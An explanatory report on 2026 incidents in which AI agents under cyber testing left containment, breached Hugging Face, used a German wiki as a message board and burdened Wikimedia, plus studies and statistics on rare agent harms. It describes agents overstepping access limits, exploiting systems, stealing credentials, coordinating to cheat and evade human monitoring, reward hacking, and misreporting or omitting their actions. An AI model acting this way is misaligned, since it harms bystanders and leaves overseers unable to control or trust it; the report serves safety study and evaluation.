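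Hugging Face had to repair the damage before it knew who had caused it. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no sign of tampering with public models or datasets. But staff worked around the clock to rebuild machines and replace login details, and the company called in outside specialists, reported the attack to law enforcement and advised users to replace their access tokens. When staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial AI models, the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a defender from an attacker. The company had to use an openly available model on its own machines instead, and it pointed out that usage policies had not restrained the attacker.

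The published dates differ in several places. OpenAI dates the compromise of Hugging Face to 11–13 July. Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by skybrian in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, has the agents inside Hugging Face's systems for about two and a half days but covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The earlier start probably reflects preparation elsewhere, since the agents were already in the Modal application on 9 July. Wijk and colleagues give both 7 and 8 July for the start of the test runs, while OpenAI says it resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

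### The warnings before the attack

OpenAI's technical report also gives a history of earlier trouble, which began in training runs, before the July tests.

- **April and May.** Agents began to write files to an internal service that OpenAI had provided for installing software. The report's main text starts on 8 May, but its closing list of events dates the first such file to 20 April. On 12 May an agent used the service to ask other agents for a missing file, and a message board grew out of such notes.
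- **26 May.** Agents used the service to reach the internet without permission. At around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed some of the forbidden internet access.
- **27 June.** A monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the service as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
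- **4–5 July.** Heavy use by the agents made the service crash. Responders found that somebody had taken administrator control of it, and OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the message board. The company restarted its cyber evaluations on 7 July.
- **8 July.** Agents reached the internet again and set up a new board.

The attack on Hugging Face began three days later. Hugging Face discovered it and announced it on 16 July, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its internal systems on 19 July and linked it to the attack the next day. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen login details and learned that Hugging Face had already done so.

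OpenAI already had software that reads a model's written reasoning and flags signs of misconduct, but was not using it on these evaluations. The company says the software's current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

Almost all of this account of missed warnings comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues did not examine the earlier training incidents or the company's response, and they did not see its report before publication. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) says OpenAI asked them to look only at 7–13 July. Wijk and colleagues give the agreed period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later.

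Within those limits, the investigators had unusually good access. They spent six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 full transcripts, which were so long that they had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents they describe as often unreliable. They took no payment apart from about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, though they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions beyond what the report notes. They stand by their findings, but acknowledge that when settling the wording they were conscious that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting investigators. Because OpenAI invited them and helped set the terms of their work, their report is stronger evidence about what the agents they investigated did than about how well OpenAI supervised those agents.

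### The routes compared

Anthropic's incident with the matching company name also forms part of Irregular's account, so the middle two rows of the table overlap.

| Test | Internet access intended? | Safeguards | Outsiders affected | Harm found | Time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, July | Yes | Classifiers off; no live monitoring of the evaluation | Open-source maintainers, other GitHub users, people who received messages | No real-world harm; limited effects and some cleaning up | Up to 3 days |
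| Anthropic, April to July | No; the prompt said there was none | Classifiers and usual monitoring off; safety training kept | Three organisations; owners of the systems that ran the package | Stolen login details; access to several hundred rows of data | About 3 months for the earliest |
| Irregular, for a few customers | No, though the environment had it | Irregular does not specify | Owner of the matching domain; a similarly named site | Stolen login details; access to a database | Irregular gives no figure |
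| OpenAI, July | No; containment failed | Classifiers off; monitoring of reasoning not running | Hugging Face, a Modal customer, holders of accounts elsewhere | Stolen login details, code and limited data; days of repair work | 8 days at OpenAI; Hugging Face noticed sooner |

AISI knew that its agents were online, and it noticed the problem soonest. Anthropic took much longer, perhaps partly because testers who believe an environment is closed have less reason to check what is leaving it, though there are too few cases to be sure. The table also does not show that deliberate access is the least harmful kind. The most serious attempt in AISI's tests failed because a maintainer was careful, and a less careful one might have accepted malicious code into software that other people use.

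### Which failures were foreseeable

Testers can foresee that an agent might try to get out even if they don't know how it would do it, and by July OpenAI had repeatedly seen its agents try. But nobody could reasonably have predicted every step these agents took. OpenAI's agents exploited weaknesses that neither the company nor the software's maker knew about.

The alert of 27 June is the hardest for OpenAI to explain, because its staff had found the message board and traced it to the right test, yet the run continued. Eight days later, according to OpenAI, the leaders who were handling the crash and decided to restart the tests did not realize that the board existed or why it mattered. Irregular points out that cyber evaluations are difficult to monitor, because an agent that is doing its job looks like an attacker, and the incidents in Irregular's own tests usually came hundreds of steps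 into a run. That difficulty could excuse missing a warning, but OpenAI's staff had noticed this one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes a failure both to notice warnings and to act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signs should have led to an earlier response.

OpenAI could also have found warning signs in its training records before the attack. When it reviewed them afterwards, it found that attempts to probe the surrounding systems had become more common during one run that contributed to the research model. In one case, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the behaviour.

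Coincidences of names like the one at Irregular are foreseeable, so the company checks for them. Leaving the connection open was a more basic oversight. A tester can check whether a supposedly closed environment has internet access by trying to open an outside page before the test begins. Anthropic says careful checks of every connection would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It also says the agents would probably not have gone online at all if the prompt had made clear which systems were part of the exercise.

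The number of simulations also made an incident more likely. Irregular says that incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, but it typically runs at least thousands of simulations before a model's release. If the rate were one in 10,000 and each run were independent, 5,000 runs would have about a 39% chance of producing at least one incident. Testers working at this scale should plan for rare events.

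AISI's case is harder to judge. AISI says it had judged open internet access an acceptable risk for earlier models but did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It already used finer controls on internet access in all its other evaluations. OpenAI had also announced the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action in AISI's test. Anthropic responded to the announcement by checking its own tests, and had stopped them by 23 July. In AISI's defence, OpenAI's agents had broken out of an enclosed environment, whereas AISI's had permission to be online, and AISI had never before seen an agent try to manipulate real people in this way. An attack on an outside computer was easier to foresee than a campaign against a maintainer.

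In all three organisations' tests, one warning sign was that an agent could not complete its task as intended. OpenAI's agents had tasks that no model had solved, some of AISI's agents had a prompt that made the challenge seem impossible, and in two of Anthropic's incidents the agent could not easily reach its simulated target. In each case the agent looked for another way, and some of these attempts reached outside systems. Testers can't always tell in advance which tasks are impossible, but they can predict that some will be and that a persistent agent will keep trying.

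### What the samples cannot show

These figures come from tests in which agents had orders to break into something and lacked the restraints that normally come with a product, so they do not measure how often a model would attack an outsider in ordinary use. OpenAI also let some of the agents work on a task for far longer than its products allow. In tests after the attack, the company found that its normal product software and instructions could make the research agents more than 100 times less likely to attack systems outside their task. That figure comes from preliminary experiments on the same benchmark, so it is not an estimate of the risk in everyday tasks such as booking a hall. AISI says it has no clear indication of similar activity outside testing.

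The percentages are also limited evidence of how often each model misbehaves. In AISI's test, unsanctioned actions occurred in 9 of the 43 runs with Mythos 5, or about one in five, and in 1 of the 35 runs with GPT-5.6 Sol. This large difference is hard to interpret because later agents used accounts and instructions that an earlier one had left behind, so one agent's conduct may have affected the results of several runs. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in 44 runs combined. Even if those runs were independent and the models equally prone to misbehave, the true rate could be as high as about 7%.

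The 700 agents in the Hugging Face attack did not decide independently, because they were reading one another's messages. Their number indicates how readily agents joined an attack once it had begun, but not how often one would begin. There is only one case from which to estimate that, or perhaps two if the earlier message board counts, and the two are connected because OpenAI had trained the research model while that board existed.

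Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, averaged across a very large mixture of tests. An agent can attack an outsider only if its connection is open, so the rate could be far higher among runs with an open connection and a real company that shared the target's name. Ranking the models is also risky, because each had a different exercise and met different evidence that its target was real. Anthropic found it encouraging that the newest of its three models stopped when it recognised a real system, but warns that this was not a controlled comparison.

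No one can tell how many incidents remain undiscovered. Anthropic found its three by looking back after another company's announcement, and AISI has begun to audit its own past evaluations. Hugging Face, which has automated monitoring and security staff, noticed its intruder, but a smaller organisation might not notice a break-in or might blame it on an ordinary criminal.

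## What agents do to people and services that share the internet

Agents can also burden outsiders without breaking into anything. They can slow down a website just by using it, or email a stranger because a page was missing. These effects are mostly milder than the attack on Hugging Face, but they can happen wherever people use agents, and they often affect organisations with little money and few staff.

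### Server load

A secretary looking for a hall available on Thursday might open five pages and give up. An agent given the same task can open every hall's calendar, check the prices, search for halls missing from the first list, and go back to compare them. A single instruction from the secretary may therefore lead to a hundred requests to other people's servers. The requests also arrive closer together, because an agent reads a page faster than a person does.

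The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that runs Wikipedia, found such a burden when it searched its own sites for OpenAI's agents. It announced its findings on 5 October 2026. According to Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026), the agents had made millions of automated requests and crawled millions of pages. They had also sent hundreds of thousands of queries to the Wikidata Query Service, which lets researchers and programmers search a free database of facts.

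That service had a partial outage in May. Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), citing Wikimedia's record of the incident, reports that half of external queries timed out and six servers returned data more than 20 hours old. Wikimedia says only that the agents' traffic may have contributed to the outage. It believes OpenAI operated the agents but does not claim to have proved it.

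The number of requests alone is a poor guide to the harm agents do to a website, because some requests take far more computing power than others. A website can send the same stored copy of a popular article to thousands of readers, but a database usually has to work out the answer to each new query. Wikipedia has up to 15 billion page views a month, so even ten million extra requests would add less than 0.1% to a month's traffic. A few hundred thousand difficult queries may do more damage than millions of page views.

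Training crawlers, which copy web pages in bulk to provide data for AI models, are a separate and older burden. OECD's *AI Training Overloads Put Online Infrastructure at Risk* (2025) describes Wikimedia's warning that crawlers were raising its costs and could disrupt its services. The foundation said in 2025 that bots had increased its bandwidth use by 50% since 2024, according to Bot Mutiny's *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis* (2026). That figure measures data sent to all kinds of bots, while the October figures count requests from one company's agents, so comparing them does not show which burden is larger. The two burdens are also likely to grow for different reasons, because crawler traffic depends on how much data developers want to collect, while an agent may return to the same page for each new task a user gives it.

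Wikimedia pays for the servers, mostly from donations, and for the staff who investigate. It says it is already bearing extra costs, and that the pressure could block human visitors if nobody deals with it.

### Volunteers' time

Agents also made unauthorised edits to Wikimedia's wikis. Almost all were tests in "sandboxes", practice areas that ordinary readers don't see, but a few were apparently attempts to misuse a citation tool. Wikipedia allows bots to edit if their operators disclose them and the community approves, but nobody had asked for approval. Volunteer editors and the Wikimedia Foundation's security teams have to find and undo such edits.

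Another agent, which edited as TomWikiAssist, took up more of the editors' attention. Particle News reports that volunteers identified it as an unapproved bot and blocked it indefinitely. The agent then published posts protesting the block. Its operator, Bryan Jacobs, called the block an overreaction and objected to the editors' efforts to find out who ran the agent, according to Gizmodo. He admitted that he "might have suggested" that it write about the episode. The protest is therefore weak evidence of what an agent will do unprompted, but the editors had to deal with it either way. On 20 March 2026, English Wikipedia adopted a policy that bans using language models to generate or rewrite article text, with narrow exceptions for translation and for copy-editing one's own writing.

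People who maintain open-source software have a similar problem. In February 2026 a maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, had a dispute with an agent, and the maintainer in AISI's test had to resist a sustained campaign to get malicious code accepted. Even well-meant contributions take time to review. An agent can generate a bug report in a few minutes, but the maintainer then has to read it, try to reproduce the fault and reply. If ten users' agents each send one plausible report that takes half an hour to check, a volunteer loses five hours. Some of the reports may be worth the effort, but a wrong report can look just like a right one until somebody checks it.

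Describing a fault properly used to take the sender some time, which limited how many reports arrived. Agents greatly reduce the sender's work, but maintainers still need as much time to handle each report. Projects can refuse reports from agents, but they would then miss some real faults.

### The German wiki

Residue is what an agent leaves online after a run, such as accounts, messages or altered pages. One example is from DseWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In May 2026, agents working on timed exercises in finding information online began writing to it. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026), OpenAI had intended these agents only to read the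 web, but they got past that limit. They used the wiki as a message board to share answers and advice on cheating and avoiding human monitoring.

Published counts of the messages differ:

- Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, gives more than 15,000 edits by agents.
- SiliconANGLE gives roughly 17,000 posts on DseWiki.
- eSecurity Planet gives about 18,000 posts across all the sites that the researchers examined, of which roughly 17,000 were suspected agent edits.
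- Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026) gives 18,000 messages on the wiki itself.
- OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* gives more than 18,000, in a summary that it marks as AI-generated.

The larger figure probably covers several sites, with about 17,000 of the posts on DseWiki. OpenAI's statement, which Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* prints in full, doesn't give a number. Even by the lowest count, agents made at least 750 times as many edits in about two months as people had made in ten years.

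The Nightingale Collective, the research group that documented the case, found 3,700 different names that agents had given themselves. The number of agents may differ, since one agent can use several names. The group could read the posts but not the agents' private reasoning, so it had to guess at some of what happened. It guessed that the agents were OpenAI's, which the company later confirmed.

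The work of removing the agents' posts fell to the wiki's moderator, who first noticed them on 2 June. Business Today (2026) reports that the moderator spent tens of hours cleaning up, and could delete about 100 pages a day while the agents were creating about 400. The agents also took steps to keep the message board going after the deletions began. According to Nolan, the activity stopped abruptly after visitors with links to OpenAI had looked at the wiki, which the researchers took as a sign that the company had found out and intervened. The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* dates the wider discovery of the case to late August.

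Deleting what agents leave behind can also destroy evidence. The researchers could reconstruct the deleted pages only because the wiki kept a history of every edit. On a site without such a history, a conscientious owner would have erased most of the record of what the agents had done.

Volunteers then began looking for other affected sites and kept finding them, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Many belonged to people who would have had little reason to expect trouble from an AI company. Reuters lists a chemistry wiki that a Massachusetts schoolteacher set up in 2008, the personal websites of two Polish technology workers and a twenty-year-old hobby site about text-editing software. None of the owners answered Reuters' messages, so it is unclear whether they know that their sites were affected. Fortune (2026) adds that one page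 at Vanderbilt University received tens of thousands of requests. Researchers quoted there point out that these agents already had permission to use the web, and think they were separate from the ones that attacked Hugging Face.

Some of what agents leave behind causes much less trouble. Wikimedia found that agents, probably OpenAI's, had used its public note-taking tool to keep notes on their tasks, apparently without coordinating with one another. Somebody still has to read even a few stray notes to find out that they are harmless.

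### How ordinary errands go wrong

The agents on DseWiki were taking tests and had an incentive to cheat. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when an agent with a harmless task runs into a minor error. They asked agents to do things like summarise a file or fetch data from a researcher's home page, then simulated an error, such as a missing file or a server reply saying it had received too many requests. They used seven types of error, and nobody tried to trick the agents.

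The researchers define an "accidental meltdown" as an unsafe or harmful response to an innocent error. They had a language model sort the agents' behaviour into 13 categories and grade its severity, and human experts reviewed samples of the results. In 1,297 (65%) of the 2,000 runs with an error, the agent showed at least one behaviour of medium or high severity. In 406 successful runs without an error, the same method found only one behaviour of medium severity and none of high severity. The agents left about half of their bad behaviour out of their final reports, so their users would often not have known about it.

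Many of the meltdowns mainly endangered the user, such as when the agent read private files or weakened a security setting. Searching far beyond the original page and contacting third parties without permission matter more for bystanders. When a web page was missing, agents running GPT-5 contacted somebody, or at least planned to, 113 times in 480 runs. This varied greatly with the software around the model. One system accounted for 65 of these cases in 120 runs, and another had none in 120. No strangers received the messages, because the researchers had replaced email with a simulation.

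In one run, an agent had to fetch a dataset from a website that kept returning "too many requests" errors. The agent looked elsewhere and found the site owner's CV, which included an email address. It sent the owner an unsolicited email asking for the data, then kept searching the owner's GitHub pages until time ran out. If a booking page were missing, the choir's agent might similarly track down the volunteer who looks after the calendar and write to her at home.

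In an early trial run for a study by Jha and colleagues, an agent couldn't find a text file on a researcher's website, so it read all the text files in the researcher's public code repositories. One of them contained a well-known AI safety test with questions about making a bioweapon. OpenAI blocked the account the agent was using, and the university's administration and campus security eventually became involved. The main study used copies of people's home pages, although the agents could still reach much of the live internet.

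The 65% figure covers only runs that contained an error, so it is not the meltdown rate for everyday errands. If one errand in twenty met such an error and agents responded as they did in the study, about 3% of errands would include a meltdown. The study is also limited by its fixed set of single errors and its heavy reliance on GPT-5, which is now more than a year old. A second language model graded 150 of the runs with meltdowns and agreed with the label in 82% of them, so the 65% figure depends partly on the grader.

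Newer models may be no safer in this respect. Among OpenAI's models from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, five of the 13 categories of behavior became more common as capability increased, including searching beyond the task on the web. Giving a model more time to think did not reduce the number of meltdowns. Runs with meltdowns tend to be longer, so stopping an agent after a set number of steps might help, but a preliminary analysis found that this made agents much less useful. An agent that stopped at the first missing page would disturb fewer people, but it would also fail at many tasks it could have completed by trying a little longer.

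Agents also have to deal with people, who may give them bad instructions. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a small group of agents fail. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.6 or Kimi K2.5. Each had its own virtual machine, an email account, long-term memory and access to a private chat server, where it could talk to its owner and other people.

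In the paper's eleven case studies, agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed sensitive information, got stuck in loops that wasted computing power and passed libellous claims to one another. One agent was under pressure to keep some information confidential but had no tool for deleting emails. It disabled its whole email program instead, without reliably checking that the information was gone. Several others reported that they had completed tasks when they had not.

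Some of these failures affect bystanders even when the attack targets the user. If a stranger persuades the secretary's agent to hand over the contents of her mailbox, both she and the choir members lose their privacy.

Shapira and colleagues set out to find failures, so their cases show what can happen but not how often. They also describe unsuccessful attempts to make agents misbehave, including one in which an agent refused to help forge the sender of an email. Humans started most of the agents' actions, and scheduled tasks often didn't run. The study is therefore better evidence of what a determined person can get an agent to do than of what agents do when left alone.

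### Many harmless agents together

A website can also fail when every agent that visits it behaves reasonably. Suppose the community centre's server can answer 20 requests a second. A person who books a hall opens about ten pages in five minutes, or one every 30 seconds, so the server can handle 600 people at once. An agent that opens one page a second uses as much capacity as 30 people, so 20 agents use all of it.

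If 25 agents arrive, the server receives 25 requests a second and can answer only 20 of them. The agents whose requests fail then try again or look for another way. In the experiments by Jha and colleagues, errors made agents take two to three times as many steps to deal with a task. Not all of those steps would be requests to the same server, but suppose the number of requests per errand doubles. If new errands keep arriving at the same rate and each agent still opens one page a second, every agent stays on the site twice as long, and soon there are about 50 on it at any moment. The server then receives 50 requests a second and can still answer only 20, so a human visitor who tries to open a page has a 40% chance of seeing it.

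No single agent caused this. If one of the original 25 had stayed away, the server would still have been overloaded. Limiting how fast each visitor can send requests wouldn't necessarily help, because one page a second is a modest pace. The centre could buy a bigger server, but it would be paying to handle a peak in traffic that its human visitors never produced.

Agents can also cause trouble when many of them make the same choice. When people find that the seven o'clock slot on Thursday is taken, some choose eight o'clock, others try Friday and a few call to complain. A thousand agents that run on the same model are more likely to react alike, and if they all choose eight o'clock, they will all request the same page. A mistake in the model can repeat on every site the agents visit, so a developer that assesses the risk one task at a time will underestimate it.

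On DseWiki, the agents also influenced one another. A single note answering a test question would have been a minor nuisance, but other agents read the notes and added their own, and each addition gave later agents more reason to come back. Shapira and colleagues also saw unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, and Tang and Saadé note that systems of interacting agents are less predictable and harder to control than single agents. Even thorough testing of each agent alone would not have shown how thousands of them would use a quiet wiki.

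### Who gains

Most of the benefits of agents go to their users. For some disabled people, an agent may provide access as well as convenience. Someone who cannot use a mouse, or whose screen reader fails on a badly designed form, might be able to book the hall by telling an agent what she wants. A website that blocks all agents to protect itself also shuts her out.

Businesses can gain as well. A hundred requests from the choir's agent are a small burden on the community centre if they end in a paid booking, and the agent may have found a hall the secretary would never have heard of. Tang and Saadé also expect agents to make work more efficient and allow new forms of economic and social coordination.

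Wikipedia gets less from an agent's visit because it has nothing to sell and depends on some readers becoming donors or editors, which an agent working for somebody else is unlikely to do. FlowingData (2025), quoting the news site 404 Media, reports that human page views on Wikipedia had fallen by about 8% from the same months of 2024. Wikimedia blames generative AI and social media, especially search engines that answer questions directly. The decline therefore doesn't measure the effect of agents, but agents that read Wikipedia for people could reduce human visits further. Wikimedia noticed the fall only after it improved its bot detection, because some automated traffic had looked human.

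The agents on DseWiki were working through exercises for OpenAI, so no user got an errand done in return for the moderator's lost hours.

Large sites can recover some of their costs by selling access. Wikimedia, for example, sells faster access to its data to companies including Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. This works for an organisation that has data AI companies want and staff to negotiate a contract. It is much less help to a chemistry teacher with an old class wiki, who would have to find out that agents had visited the site and then work out who should be billed.

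## Estimating harms that no test has yet shown

A developer usually has to estimate how often its agents will harm outsiders from a limited number of test runs. If the choir's booking agent does something harmful once in 10,000 errands, a test of 1,000 errands has about a 90% chance of finding nothing wrong. A clean test still makes high rates of harm unlikely, and the developer can easily calculate how high a rate remains plausible.

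### The rule of three

Suppose that every run has the same chance *p* of causing harm and that no run affects another. The chance that a single run is harmless is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* runs are all harmless is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually look for the value of *p* at which such a clean record would be only 5% likely:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. If the true rate were higher than that, more than 95% of such tests would show at least one harm.

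After 1,000 runs without harm, the upper limit on the harm rate is about 3 in 1,000, or 3,000 harmful errands in a million. The true number could also be zero, and 1,000 runs are too few to show whether it is closer to zero or to 3,000.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who had not yet had a disastrous complication with a procedure. It works for more than about 30 cases. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the rule becomes too pessimistic when people combine several limits. If a tester checks ten steps of the choir's errand separately, with 1,000 clean runs each, the limit for each step is 0.3%. Adding these limits gives 3% for the whole errand, but all ten steps are very unlikely to be at their limits at once.

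*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies similar reasoning to safety tests of AI models. At a harm rate of 1%, a test of 299 prompts has a 5% chance of missing the harm. Rarer harms are much easier to miss. If a model does harm once in 1,000 prompts, a test of 520 prompts has a 59% chance of finding none. Halving the harm rate raises that chance only to 77%, so a clean result is poor evidence that the developer has halved the rate.

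Kaur proposes provoking the harm instead of waiting for it. If a procedure produces harm 90% of the time in an unsafe model and 10% of the time in a safe one, one clean result is as informative as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at the one-in-1,000 rate. That result helps the tester judge whether the model is safe or unsafe, but the developer still wouldn't know how often the harm would occur on ordinary tasks.

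Published results often lack the figures the formula needs. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined zero or near-zero results from several developers. One OpenAI result came from repeated attempts at a single task, while a Gemini report allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on the task. None of these counts is a number of independent runs, and a reported 0% may be rounded. The paper selected one claim per developer, so it does not show how common the problem is.

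### Rates from the 2026 incidents

When a test has found some harm, a similar calculation gives a range of plausible rates. AISI's test and Anthropic's first review both provide the necessary counts. In a later assessment, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, and described a much wider search of about 481 million transcripts. The author calculated the rates and intervals in this table from those counts.

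| What the count covers | Count | Rate per million | 95% interval, per million |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, runs with unsanctioned actions | 10 of 122 | 82,000 (8.2%) | 45,000–144,000 (4.5–14.4%) |
| Anthropic, incidents in the first review | 3 of 141,006 | 21 | 4–62 |
| Anthropic, runs in the first review | 6 of 141,006 | 43 | 16–93 |
| Anthropic, incidents in the wider search | 4 of about 481 million | 0.008 | 0.002–0.02 |

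AISI's rate is nearly 4,000 times the incident rate in Anthropic's first review, but its test was not necessarily that much more dangerous. AISI counted any unsanctioned action in a single challenge where every agent had internet access, whereas Anthropic counted only break-ins across many different tests.

Anthropic's wider search found one more incident, but the incident rate fell by a factor of about 2,600. The search included training environments and many evaluations unrelated to hacking, so it greatly increased the number of transcripts without adding many opportunities for an attack. Anthropic hasn't published a rate for only the runs with an open connection, which would be more useful to website owners.

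A single run is even weaker evidence. The research model stopped when it recognised a real system, which had seemed encouraging. When Anthropic re-ran the model from points in the same record, the model continued the attack in most cases, and the company now says the original outcome may have been lucky.

### Kinds of harm nobody has seen

The rule of three works only for harms that a tester can recognise. Good–Turing estimation gives the chance of meeting a kind of harm that nobody has listed yet. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, and *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) traces it to his codebreaking with Alan Turing at Bletchley Park.

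The estimated chance that the next harm will be of a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of harms observed. If the choir agent's developer has logged 40 harms, mostly false bookings and misdirected emails, and five kinds appear only once, that chance is about 5/40, or 12.5%.

Of the 40 entries in the log, 35 have at least one other entry of the same kind. The remaining five have none, so each would have been a new kind of harm if it had happened last. Since the order of the entries is a matter of chance, about one harm in eight should be of a kind not already in the log.

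The 12.5% is the estimated chance that the next harm will be of a new kind. If the 40 harms came from 20,000 errands, the chance that the next errand will produce a new kind of harm is only about 5 in 20,000, or one in 4,000.

With only 40 entries, the estimate is very rough. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives a guaranteed margin of error for the method. At 95% confidence, the margin is about 83 percentage points for 40 entries, which is too wide to be useful, and about five points for 10,000. The guarantee has to hold for every possible mixture of kinds, so the actual error will often be smaller. The estimate also depends on how finely the developer sorts the log. If "emailed a stranger" and "emailed a former member" count as two kinds instead of one, more kinds may appear only once, which would raise the estimate.

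Developers also look at results as they come in, and one who recalculates after every run and stops at the first reassuring number will stop too early more often than the stated confidence level suggests. In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) constructed an upper limit on the chance that the next session shows a new kind of failure. The limit remains valid however often the developer checks it. They tested it on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents, in which they identified 538 kinds of failure. With correct labels for every failure, their method needed 3,045 sessions on average to establish that this chance was below 10%. A 10% limit would be a poor standard for an agent that runs a million errands a day, since at first a new kind of failure could still appear about once every ten errands.

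Li and colleagues also tested a version that relies mostly on an AI model to label failures and checks only some of the labels. It needed just 896 checked labels, but 8,943 sessions. On the live internet, reducing the tester's checking in this way could increase the burden on everyone else, because it requires nearly three times as many sessions.

### Forecasting from near misses

Good–Turing estimation does not indicate what the surprise will be. A developer that can name a behaviour in advance may be able to forecast how the risk will grow with use, even if the behaviour has never appeared in a test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) developed a method for this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*.

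An ordinary test records only whether a request produced the behaviour. Jones and colleagues measured the chance that it would, which they call the elicitation probability. Requests with chances of one in 10,000 and one in 100 million will both look safe in most tests, but the first is far more dangerous. Measuring such small chances by repeatedly generating answers would take a great deal of computation, so in most of their experiments they calculated the probability of one particular harmful answer directly from the model.

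Jones and colleagues then examined how the riskiest request changes as the number of requests grows. In an invented example, the riskiest of 100 requests has a chance of 1 in 10⁸, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a chance of 1 in 10⁴. The exponent has halved from 8 to 4. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in requests, the riskiest of 10,000 will have a chance of 1 in 100, and the riskiest of 100,000 will have a chance of 1 in 10. Under this pattern, −log(−log *p*) rises in a straight line with log *n*, where *p* is the chance for the riskiest of *n* requests. The researchers fitted the line to the ten riskiest requests in a test and extended it. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, gives some reason to expect a straight line.

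One test of this forecasting method used requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Of the forecasts that used 900 requests to predict the risk among 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sizes tested, 72% were that close, and the average error was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

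These results are useful for such a difficult problem, but they come from settings very different from that of an agent booking halls. The models date from 2024, and they answered single requests or multiple-choice questions instead of carrying out long tasks. No forecast covered more than 1,000 times as many requests as the test. Jones and colleagues also assumed that requests in real use would resemble those in the test, and that attackers would not adapt.

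Later researchers have looked for ways to measure small probabilities with fewer samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful answers so that they occur often enough to study, then estimates how likely they are without steering. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) took real conversations with an older model, removed identifying details and had a new model write the next reply. They used the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model would misbehave after release. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and 20 kinds of misbehaviour. When a kind of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common after release, the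 simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change in 84% of cases. In the cases where they could compare the simulation with OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts, the simulation was right 92% of the time and the prompts were right 54% of the time.

But for GPT-5.4, the simulation was no better overall than assuming nothing would change from the previous model. Its worst forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 for a behaviour that occurred 35.2 times per 100,000 after release, about 21 times as often. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, especially when the model uses tools whose results depend on the outside world. Agents on the live internet use such tools constantly. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) adds that this kind of simulation loses precision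 when events are rare enough.

### Runs that affect one another

All these methods rest on assumptions that the test may not check. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026), which studies statistical guarantees for agents that perform multi-step tasks, warns that the guaranteed level of safety can change substantially if those assumptions change.

The assumption that runs are independent is the easiest to violate. Suppose 1,000 clean runs consist of 20 tasks repeated 50 times each, and whether an agent does harm depends entirely on the task. The developer then has only 20 independent observations, and the upper limit is about 14%, not 0.3%. The interval for AISI's test is also too narrow, because some agents built on what an earlier agent had left online. In four of Anthropic's six runs, the agent attacked the same company in the same exercise, so the interval for incidents is more trustworthy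 than the one for runs.

When agents can communicate, even an accurate average can be misleading. A rate of one harmful run in 10,000 could mean 100 separate minor incidents in a million runs, or months without any harm followed by 100 agents disrupting one small wiki at the same time. The wiki's moderator could probably cope with one or two agents, but not 100.

### New models and new conditions

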